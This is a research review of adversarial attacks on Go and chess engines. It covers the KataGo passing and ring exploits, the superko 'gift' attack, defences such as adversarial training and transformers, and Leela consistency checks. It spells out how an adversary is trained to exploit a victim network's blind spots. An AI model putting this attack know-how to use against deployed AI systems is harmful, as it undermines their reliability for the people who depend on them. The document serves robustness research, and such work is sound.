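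Search corrected most errors because the value network usually evaluated the resulting positions correctly. In one position, the policy network gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that led to a draw than to one that won. The value network rated the winning move much higher, so the search switched to it after a few visits.

In one pawn endgame, a wrong value estimate made search replace a correct move with a mistake. The policy network ranked a winning pawn move first, but the value network rated a drawing king move higher. The engine still chose the king move at 1,600 visits and settled on the winning move only from 2,700. In another position, it needed about 12,000 visits to find a win. Larger searches eventually corrected every chess example that Haque and colleagues studied in detail.

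Those are very simple endgames, however. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* also tests the engine on a random 1% of the more than 200 million positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The drawn positions were again much harder for the engine than the won ones. More search also helped, but even with a deep search, the strongest network was still far from solving some difficult five-piece positions.

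Go has no such tablebases, because the board fills up as the game goes on instead of emptying. Husna and Müller (2025) used specially constructed endgames in *Analysing KATAGO*. Safe stones divide the board into small independent areas, and an exact solver analyses each area and combines the results. They started with 22 problems from a mathematical book on Go endgames, all of which White can win by half a point. They then created easier positions by letting the solver play several of the problems to the end.

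KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the original problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. In 126 positions from the solver's games, the figures were 94% and 98%. Many of those positions had between four and ten winning moves, so a correct answer didn't always show that KataGo had evaluated the position correctly. In 125 of them, which had one clearly largest type of move, KataGo with 100 visits chose a move that kept the win 98% of the time, but chose the largest move only 85% of the time.

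Husna and Müller then doubled the number of search visits ten times, to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move at P9 after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing move, because it rated both winning and losing moves as good.

In another problem, the only winning move was K1. The policy network gave it a probability of about 10%, high enough for the search to consider it easily. Even with more than 200,000 visits, KataGo switched among three losing moves and never chose K1. It put White's chance of winning between 30% and 34%, although White had a forced win. This failure supports Wu's remark about search more strongly than the chess results do, and it can't be explained by the search never trying the right move.

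KataGo also played White against the solver from 120 of the solver's positions and lost 11 games. The solver won all 120 when it played White. KataGo's search was 500 visits per move according to the paper, but 100 according to the talk. The 9% loss rate is less precise than a sample of 120 suggests, because the positions came from only nine original problems and many were successive stages of the same game.

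Many of these mistakes lose a point or less, and most competent amateurs would probably make some of them too, so not all of them are blind spots in the sense used here. They still form a pattern. KataGo confused long corridors of similar value and often played a simple capture instead of a slightly larger move elsewhere. Neither study drew its positions from actual games, so neither measured a trigger rate.

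### The selection effect in user reports

dhu163 wrote that he would not have dared to post the missed kill if KataGo had not eventually agreed with him. His caution was reasonable. When an amateur and a superhuman engine disagree, the amateur is usually wrong. But this means that a user who correctly spots an error may keep quiet if the engine never changes its assessment.

The reported errors therefore tend to be errors someone can prove. A ladder either works or fails, and a user can play out a capture to the end. sunshower had an older network that read the ladder correctly. It is much harder to prove that an engine has misjudged a vague positional advantage in the opening, so few such errors would appear in forum posts even if they were common. The posts can also contain mistaken claims, as in the argument over Ueno's cut.

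A deeper search can find errors that people miss, but its reliability depends on the game. In the chess study, the strong network made 47,586 mistakes without search, of which at most 714 could have remained after a search of 400 visits. Comparing the network's move with the search result would therefore have warned a user about at least 98.5% of the mistakes, and only the tablebase revealed the rest. In the Go problem with K1, the same check would have falsely reassured the user, because the search kept recommending losing moves.

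KataGo's developers have used it to build opening books for small boards. According to one KataGo page, the deeper search for a book corrected an evaluation error the engine had made in live analysis. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that some branches can remain wrong after hundreds of thousands or even millions of playouts. Even the 7×7 books almost certainly still contain mistaken evaluations. The developers can identify positions where the engine is obviously unsure, but they have no comparable way to find the ones where it is confident and wrong.

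Repairs are subject to the same selection, because Wu can add a position to training only after somebody has recognised the error. dhu163 remarked in 2021 that people were finding bugs less often. KataGo had certainly improved, but we would also expect fewer reports if training had mainly removed the errors that users could notice.

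## KataGo and the circular groups it misjudges

By 2022, KataGo had trained on the Flying Dagger opening and many other positions where users had caught it making mistakes, but its strongest network still misjudged large cyclic groups. Wang and colleagues did not know about this weakness when they started, and the adversary they trained had to learn Go from scratch. It beat the network in almost every game by making such groups appear.

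### Training the adversary

When an ordinary engine searches, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network. In its search, it chose its own moves by the usual formula and sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. A trap that works only against a bad reply normally looks like a poor plan, because the search soon finds the good reply. In the adversary's search, such a trap looks promising if KataGo's network tends to choose the bad reply.

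These predictions were imperfect because KataGo normally improves on its policy network by searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they mostly used the version that needed less.

Since the adversary could not copy KataGo's weights, its own network started from random ones. This also encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly stronger KataGo. But a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it would have learned very little from wins and losses alone. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, which it could learn from even in lost games, and had it play weaker victims first. KataGo's developers publish their old networks, so the adversary played 11 of them in order,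 from a very early one to the strongest, all without search. The researchers then gave the strongest network more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary moved up to the next of these 28 stages once it won more than half its games, or more than three-quarters in the later stages.

The training run took as much computing as one V100 graphics processor would do in about six years. That is 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo's own training, which is a minimum, so the true share may be lower. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million, but the late stages took a lot of computing because the victim searched so heavily. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

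### The passing exploit

The first weakness the method found was in when KataGo chooses to pass, and it didn't involve circular groups. KataGo trained under computer rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive when both players pass. The adversary took one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones prevented KataGo's area from counting as territory. KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games this way. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

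Two human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones, and KataGo would have won. Some critics therefore suspected that KataGo had passed because it was set to follow human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that the settings for this were off, so KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on.

Learning this exploit took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, but the exploit stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The researchers also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has useful moves left, and the adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they trained the next adversary against the patched KataGo so that it would have to learn a more interesting attack.

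### How the ring attack works

The second adversary learned to exploit rings gradually. A Go expert on the team looked at sample games from different points in the adversary's training. At first it beat weak networks by exploiting miscounted liberties, without a strategy the expert could recognise. Later it lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could capture but often didn't. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not, and the trick failed against even moderate search. About halfway through training, the adversary switched mainly to rings. Near the end, it finally learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance, and it then began to win consistently against KataGo with search.

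The expert also analysed one typical game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. A strong human playing Black would also have been well ahead. At move 20, White began to build a small group, in one quarter of the board, that any player would normally regard as dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edge and left the centre to Black. The expert suspected that this helped White later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that White's moves there seemed to need no answer.

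White started using its "dead" stones at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded a black group in the top left that had looped around those stones and connected back to itself. Black could have saved the group with a simple move at any time until move 189. The expert thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it. After move 189 the group could not escape, but the game lasted another 109 moves.

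In most games, KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often collapses one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary gives away most of the board to set up this capture, so it usually loses by a very large margin if the attack fails. The attack also needs space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

### Results against deeper search

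The adversary used 600 visits per move against KataGo. These are its results against KataGo and two engines that it had never played in training:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched against passing | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched against passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
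| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

With ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The sample is only 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate is wide, at about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for a program that loses to novices.

More search helped KataGo in some positions. The expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an older adversary, each at the last point where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

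But the older adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, while the final adversary had trained against much deeper search and its traps were better hidden. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in games against less search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits in each, but it still chose a losing move every time. This is the same limit on search that Wu described after the missed kill in KataGo's game against itself.

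### Other engines and human players

The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may not reflect a better understanding of rings by those engines, because its search still predicted their replies with KataGo's network and was often wrong. Wu wrote on the discussion site LessWrong that he had tried both engines on test positions and that they misjudged rings just as badly as KataGo did. He expected that an adversary trained against either engine would win consistently.

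Human players provide better evidence on this point, because they can adapt to the engine they are playing. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

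Pelrine then won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Nine games is a small sample, but his win rate was far above the adversary's 6.1%, even allowing for the difference in visits. He also beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the method to beat several engines, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program Fine Art.

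His method was to build a small group, let the engine surround it, then surround the engine's ring from outside and capture it before the engine defended. Meanwhile, he had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. One user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still lost the game. Another user there succeeded against a bot with 50 playouts.

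Finding the attack took a great deal of computing, but a person can learn it from a few game records and then apply it, with almost no computing, to engines that the adversary never trained against.

### Counting the same liberties more than once

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that KataGo is a *convolutional network*, which has the neighbour-to-neighbour design described earlier. To judge a long group, such a network mostly has to pass information along it one stone at a time.

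Suppose a stone receives the message that there are three liberties to its east. If it has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Similar messages travel the other way. In a group with ordinary branches, each message eventually reaches an end, and adding them up gives the right total. In a ring, the message comes back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with eight liberties might then appear to have 16 or 24, and KataGo would rate it as safe and not defend it. The network could overcount eyes in the same way.

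A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from. Wu argues that this is harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, while the simple method works in more than 99.9% of ordinary games. Training therefore provides little pressure to replace it. The network handles small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

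The best evidence that the ring matters comes from edited positions. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. This counts against another theory from the Online Go Server thread, that KataGo mistakes the inside of the ring for an eye and ignores the enemy stones there. If that were the cause, breaking the ring in this way should make no difference.

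Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and looked inside the network. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. KataGo's evaluation changed sharply. They traced the difference to a few channels (parallel streams of information) in the network's 26th layer, and found no such difference when they changed a stone in a ring that was already broken. This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

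Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. RobertJasiek, who started the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, objected there that nobody had reverse-engineered the network, so the explanation was guesswork. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied. He added that KataGo's predictions of who would own each point showed him which groups it rated as likely to survive, and that the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring.

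Later evidence weakens one part of Wu's explanation. The project team trained a Go engine based on a transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on passing information between neighbours, and it was also vulnerable to the attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* concludes that convolutional networks are not the root cause. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The other part of his explanation, that rings are too rare in training for a network to learn to judge them correctly, could apply to both types of network.

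### How often rings occur in ordinary games

Wu estimated that large cyclic groups that are not already safe for some other reason "probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games". He said a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Both estimates are an expert's impressions, not counts. If the leagues he had in mind produce 1,000 games a year, one case every three years would be about 0.03% of games. The true rate could be higher, because commentators probably ignore cyclic groups that don't affect the result.

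Wu also started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The share was initially 0.08%, and he later put it at a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's evaluations changed dramatically within two months, so he inferred that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of self-play games. The inference is reasonable but imprecise, because he had picked the positions by hand and included contrasting examples that would rarely occur in ordinary games.

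The adversary wins 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, about a thousand times Wu's figure of 0.1%. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research team's summary, likewise states that such positions rarely occur in human games but that a simple strategy can reliably create them.

However, Wu's 0.1% is an upper estimate of the trigger rate, t, in ordinary games, while the 97.3% is how often KataGo loses to one particular opponent. That loss rate depends on both the trigger rate in those games and the chance that KataGo then fails. The expert reviewed ten games that the adversary lost, and in all ten KataGo had formed a ring or was one stone short of one. In four of them the adversary missed a chance to capture it, and in the other six KataGo broke out. The adversary therefore seems to produce the trigger in nearly every game, and most of the thousandfold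 difference comes from t.

KataGo must lose fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games because of rings. Wu pointed out in an *Ars Technica* article about go that a ring is often alive anyway, in which case overrating it may do no harm. If the ring is in danger, the opponent still has to notice and capture it, and the capture has to be large enough to change the result. If only one ring in ten made KataGo lose, the loss rate would be at most 0.01%, and the adversary's win rate would be about 10,000 times higher.

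We also can't tell from the ratio which source causes more losses, because that depends on how often an adversary plays. Suppose one opponent in a thousand used the ring attack and won 97.3% of the time. KataGo would then lose about 0.1% of all its games to the attack. Natural rings would cause that many losses only if Wu's upper estimate were exact and KataGo lost every game in which one formed.

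A rate below 0.1% can still produce many cases. Even at 0.001%, more than 500 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games would have included dangerous rings. So KataGo's training probably included such rings, but much too rarely for it to learn from them. At 0.1%, 100,000 games on a server would include about 100 with dangerous rings, so it would be surprising if nobody had seen an engine misjudge one before the attack.

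### Earlier sightings of the error

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of the circular-group weakness, but a post in the *Ars Technica* thread reports that engines like AlphaZero were known, "as of a few years ago", to misjudge *two-headed dragons*. Go players already had this name for ring-shaped groups that can live with eyes that would not be real in an ordinary group, because the stones around each eye connect the long way round the ring.

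The user lightvector, whom *Adversarial policies in Go* identifies as David Wu, wrote the post around December 2022, when he had just started adding rings to KataGo's training. In RobertJasiek's later thread, he dated the first discovery to "like 2020 or 2021" and thought he had tested a third engine, MiniGo, as well as ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. All of them made the same error.

These are recollections from after the attack, and the dates are approximate. Wu doesn't say who first noticed the problem or whether it came up in a normal game, in analysis or in a constructed position. His own tests of other engines were a small targeted search, since he already knew what kind of position to try. The sighting that prompted them may have come from ordinary use, but his posts don't establish that.

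Wu called the two-headed dragon a "frequent misevaluation". In the same post he said that rings were rare in professional games, so he must have meant that engines often misjudged them when they appeared. In the terms used earlier, he knew that f was high and t was low. He apparently did not know that an opponent could raise t to nearly 100%. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that the weakness could be exploited consistently.

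A strange evaluation of one position does not show that an opponent could use the flaw to beat KataGo. KataGo might have avoided forming rings against an opponent who wanted one, or evaluated the danger correctly a few moves later, when it could still defend. An opponent who gave up most of the board to build the trap might also not have gained enough from the capture to win. Finding out required playing whole games. Wu described the adversary as the first attempt to automate playing for these positions.

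A person might have worked out the attack from the earlier sightings. Pelrine needed no computer while he played, and a user in the Online Go Server thread mentions specialists who could force Leela Zero into ladders it misread. But Pelrine had studied the adversary's games, and no one is known to have developed the ring attack without them. Someone may have beaten an engine this way earlier and never published the game.

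KataGo's developer knew about the misjudgement at least a year before the attack, so the claim that only targeted search revealed this blind spot is too strong. Targeted search revealed that an opponent could use the misjudgement to win almost every game, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

The adversary also supplied positions for training KataGo, which the earlier sightings had not. A user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* explains that Wu usually repaired blind spots with positions from professional games in which the human had found a better move than KataGo. Professional games contained too few rings for this. When Wu finally added rings to KataGo's training in December 2022, he took the positions from the adversary's games.

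## New attacks on Go engines trained against the old one

KataGo's repair of December 2022 changed its training very little. At first, about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a ring position. Wu later added other arrangements of the same trap that players on Go servers had found. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the old adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website.

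The team then trained the adversary further, this time against the repaired network. The adversary moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side and won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%). The repair made KataGo much harder to beat, but the network had not learned to evaluate rings in general.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: hand-picked positions like Wu's, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of the convolutional network. They attacked each by training new adversaries with Wang and colleagues' method. One of their standards, close to this report's idea of a blind spot, is that a robust engine should never lose a game that a player of ordinary skill would reliably win by taking over at the critical moment. None of the defended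 engines met this standard. An amateur can defeat nearly all of these ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring dies.

### Hand-picked positions

The first target was KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. The adversary trained against successive KataGo networks released between August and December. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training on ring positions had blocked many of the easier attacks and left only narrower ones.

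In February 2024, Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, again starting from the 2023 one that had won 47%. The extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the estimated compute used to train the May network. The total was 9% when the earlier training it built on is included. The new adversary made larger, longer rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

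It also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained specifically against that network. The weakness with larger rings therefore existed before the February repair, but the previous adversary had not found it.

Wu thinks there are so many of these traps because rings vary widely but are rare in self-play. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled, and every group involved can have a different number of liberties. Ordinary races between large groups are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. What the network learns from those races doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Training leads an adversary to one weak combination more or less by chance and then does little to push it toward others. If this is right, the number of known traps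 is a poor guide to how many remain. Ordinary play is unlikely to reveal the rest, because each variant is even rarer than rings as a whole.

The repair also made KataGo harder for human attackers to beat. Pelrine had beaten the unrepaired version almost every time. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, he failed more than 20 times before he beat the December network at 512 visits with the first of the new ring attacks. In the game he won, he made his decisive threat look like a normal move by having it also capture a valuable "tail" of stones. KataGo gave up the tail, which still left it with a large lead if the ring survived, but then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring. The attack with larger rings was easier to copy, and he won with it at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

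### The gift attack

One successful attack on the December network did not use rings. To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues started from a copy of the original adversary saved early in its training, before it had learned to build rings. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computing as training the network. The adversary won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, which is above the 64 visits where Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play.

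The attack relies on *positional superko*, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo plays White and has one stone inside a black group that is effectively dead. White adds a second stone next to the first, and Black captures both by playing one stone. White can't immediately recapture that stone, because doing so would recreate the position from before White added the second stone. White has to play somewhere else first, and Black uses the extra turn to make a second eye, which saves the group.

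White would gain nothing by giving up two stones, even without the superko rule. Tseng and colleagues also found the move strange because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. However, those marks cover only the current position, and the recapture doesn't become illegal until two moves after the gift.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. In more than 99.9% of positions, the rule makes no difference. The shape used in the attack is fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order, so superko doesn't matter and the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from these cases and doesn't easily learn the rare exception.

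This differs from his explanation for rings, which is that self-play rarely produces them. Self-play produces this shape regularly, and nearly every example trains KataGo to treat it as safe. Someone watching KataGo's ordinary games could see it give away two stones many times and conclude only that it sometimes wastes a move.

*Positional adversarial training* includes a game in which this happened. KataGo rated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was not yet dangerous, and repeated the offer in two places over the following moves. After the adversary made an eye at move 263, another such offer would bring the adversary's group at the top back to life. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It was probably still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

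Search corrects this error much more easily than errors about rings. Wu describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, and the adversary does much worse when KataGo searches heavily. Pelrine beat the December network with the gift attack at one visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits he could still set up the shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The error was also easy to fix. After Wu added gift positions to the training data in February 2024, the May network won all 200 test games at 512 visits.

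The training on rings doesn't seem to have caused the problem, since Wu tested older networks on the same positions and found that they misjudged them too. The defect had at first looked recent because the adversary worked mainly against the December network, but the adversary had probably specialised in luring that network into these positions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of finding an attack and defending against it, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round the victim trained first, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the victim's win rate levelled off, the adversary trained against the new victim.

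Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and kept its defences against earlier adversaries. Over nine rounds, training the victims to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

The ninth adversary, which no later victim trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary in the series used rings. One built a very large group inside the ring, several used small groups, and the last tended to build a small diamond shape. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, since someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all.

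The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims. They won 81% and 91% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The first adversary threatened to cut a normally safe connection in KataGo's ring. The victim protected the connection by filling the ring's last liberty, although it could have captured one of several stones instead. The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds gave the engine some protection against unfamiliar attackers when it searched deeply. But the engine also became weaker at ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim.

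The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly, which made their victims look robust, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those victims, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor versions of the attack. They also trained an adversary that started with KataGo's own 2022 network, and it made no visible progress against that network in 50 million training steps. The original adversary had started from random weights and beaten the same network almost every time. Surviving one targeted search is limited evidence that an engine is safe, because a different starting point may lead to an attack that works.

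### A transformer engine against professionals and adversaries

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. The training took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's. They estimated its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. The transformer then played three games against professionals at 65,536 visits, and *Vision transformer* analyses those games with KataGo's help.

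The engine beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after Li started the Flying Dagger opening with moves 8 to 12. The engine made several slight errors up to move 33, then a more serious one at move 34 and others at moves 36 and 38. Li had a considerable advantage by move 61 and kept it until the engine resigned. The engine, a transformer, had trained without the extra positions that had helped KataGo with this opening.

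Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, which the engine won by 4 points. The engine offered the Flying Dagger at move 11 of that game, and Li declined. So the opening was played or offered in two of the three games, and ordinary opponents would probably have exposed the problem fairly soon. Li may have chosen it in the first game because he knew engines mishandled it, in which case his choice was partly a targeted search. One loss to a professional is also weak evidence by itself, since the engine was at about the level of the best humans, but the history of other engines with this opening makes the evidence more convincing.

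The three professional games did not reveal the transformer engine's weakness with rings. At Wu's upper estimate of one dangerous ring in 1,000 games, there was only a 0.3% chance that one would appear in them. The original adversary, which had never played this engine, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, the setting the engine had used against the professionals. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at that setting. The adversary's extra training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters as many as the engine's own training.

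Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is the likely cause of the problem, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different architecture would solve it.

Some evidence suggests that architecture helps. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both had ten blocks of layers and learned from a million games by strong human players. Each then played the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times per opening. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at recognising whether a ladder worked, with 80% accuracy compared with 59%.

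However, these networks learned from human games and were much smaller than KataGo's strongest ones. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's repaired networks did even better against the original adversary but still lost to new ones.

### Networks released since May 2024

Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024, because this would have required adapting their code to a newer version of the program. KataGo has since changed a great deal. Its training site announced two strong new networks in March and April 2026, and its developers released transformer networks that summer. AI Sensei, a game-review site, reports in *Transformers are here* significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. However, AI Sensei is describing its own service,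 and it gives no results for rings. By late August, KaTrain, a program for playing and studying with KataGo, included version 1.18.1 of the engine.

There appear to be no published results from training a new adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024, so nobody outside the project can say with confidence whether the current networks are robust. There is little reason to assume they are, because the researchers attacked repaired networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, and each time a newly trained adversary won a large share of games at 4,096 visits. The new transformers may do better, since they are far stronger than the one the researchers built, but greater strength did not protect the earlier networks.

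KataGo's ratings can't settle the question, because they come from about two million games between KataGo networks. According to KataGo's site, these games involve a variety of networks, which helps when the networks have different weaknesses. But if they all misjudge rings and none of them tries to build one, the weakness has almost no effect on the ratings.

Matches against people are another check, but so far they have not been very informative. In 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo reportedly won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a known exploit. Two stones is a large advantage for a player of his level, so he could have won without finding any blind spot.

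## Random and targeted testing of the same system

The ratio between the KataGo adversary's win rate and Wu's estimate of how often dangerous rings arise in ordinary games is only a rough guide to how much targeted search adds. A better comparison uses both random and targeted testing on the same system and counts the same kind of failure in each. Three research groups did this between 2018 and 2023, with chess engines, simulated bodies and vehicles, and a text filter. Their experiments measured the difference directly, although the systems are old and only the chess engines were superhuman.

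### Four consistency checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero at 400 visits per position, which they regard as enough for superhuman play. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Each of their four consistency checks compares two ratings that should agree.

A *forced move* is a player's only legal move, so playing it can't change either side's prospects, and the rating should be the same before and after. The rating should also stay the same after the engine's own *recommended move*, because the rating already assumes best play. *Position mirroring* swaps White's and Black's set-ups, as described earlier. *Board transformations* rotate or reflect the whole board. They leave the prospects unchanged only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no castling rights.

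For the first three checks, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level human games. They defined the middle game as after move 15 with at least ten pieces left, along with some further conditions. Positions with many pieces but no pawns are rare in such games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 random pawnless positions with the same four pieces on each side. They tried seven transformations of each position and recorded the largest difference.

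| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In roughly 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%), playing Leela's recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. Leela's estimate fell to 0% once the researchers played that move, because it allowed White a mating attack that the search found only when it started one move later. AlphaGo's estimate against Lee Sedol similarly fell only after several more moves.

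Suppose an engine makes 40 decisions in a game and each has a 0.03% chance of being such a case. The share of games with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^40 ≈ 1.2%

or about one game in 84. This is a rough figure, because successive positions in a game are not independent. An engine that misjudges one position may well misjudge the next, which would concentrate the errors in fewer games. The positions also came from humans' middle games, whereas Leela would reach different positions and would make some of its 40 decisions in the opening and the endgame.

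Leela can also rate positions inconsistently without losing the game. Its first rating may have been too high even though its move was the best available, or the second rating may be the wrong one. But the checks miss any error that the engine makes consistently. KataGo's misjudgement of rings would probably pass a test that rotates the board, because the rotated position would still contain the ring. Comparing ratings before and after the recommended move would probably expose the error only near the end of the game, when KataGo's estimate collapses. So 1.2% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often Leela loses through misjudgement.

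### A genetic search for larger contradictions

Fluri and colleagues also ran a targeted search using a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was turned by 180 degrees. It then selected high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and made small changes, such as moving a piece to another square. It repeated these steps for at most 20 generations before starting again with new random boards, until it had tested 50,000 boards. The algorithm needed only Leela's ratings, not its weights.

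The researchers ran this search three times and compared it with 50,000 random boards, all at 1,600 visits:

| Difference in rating | Random | Genetic, run 1 | Genetic, run 2 | Genetic, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
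| Above 1.0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% |

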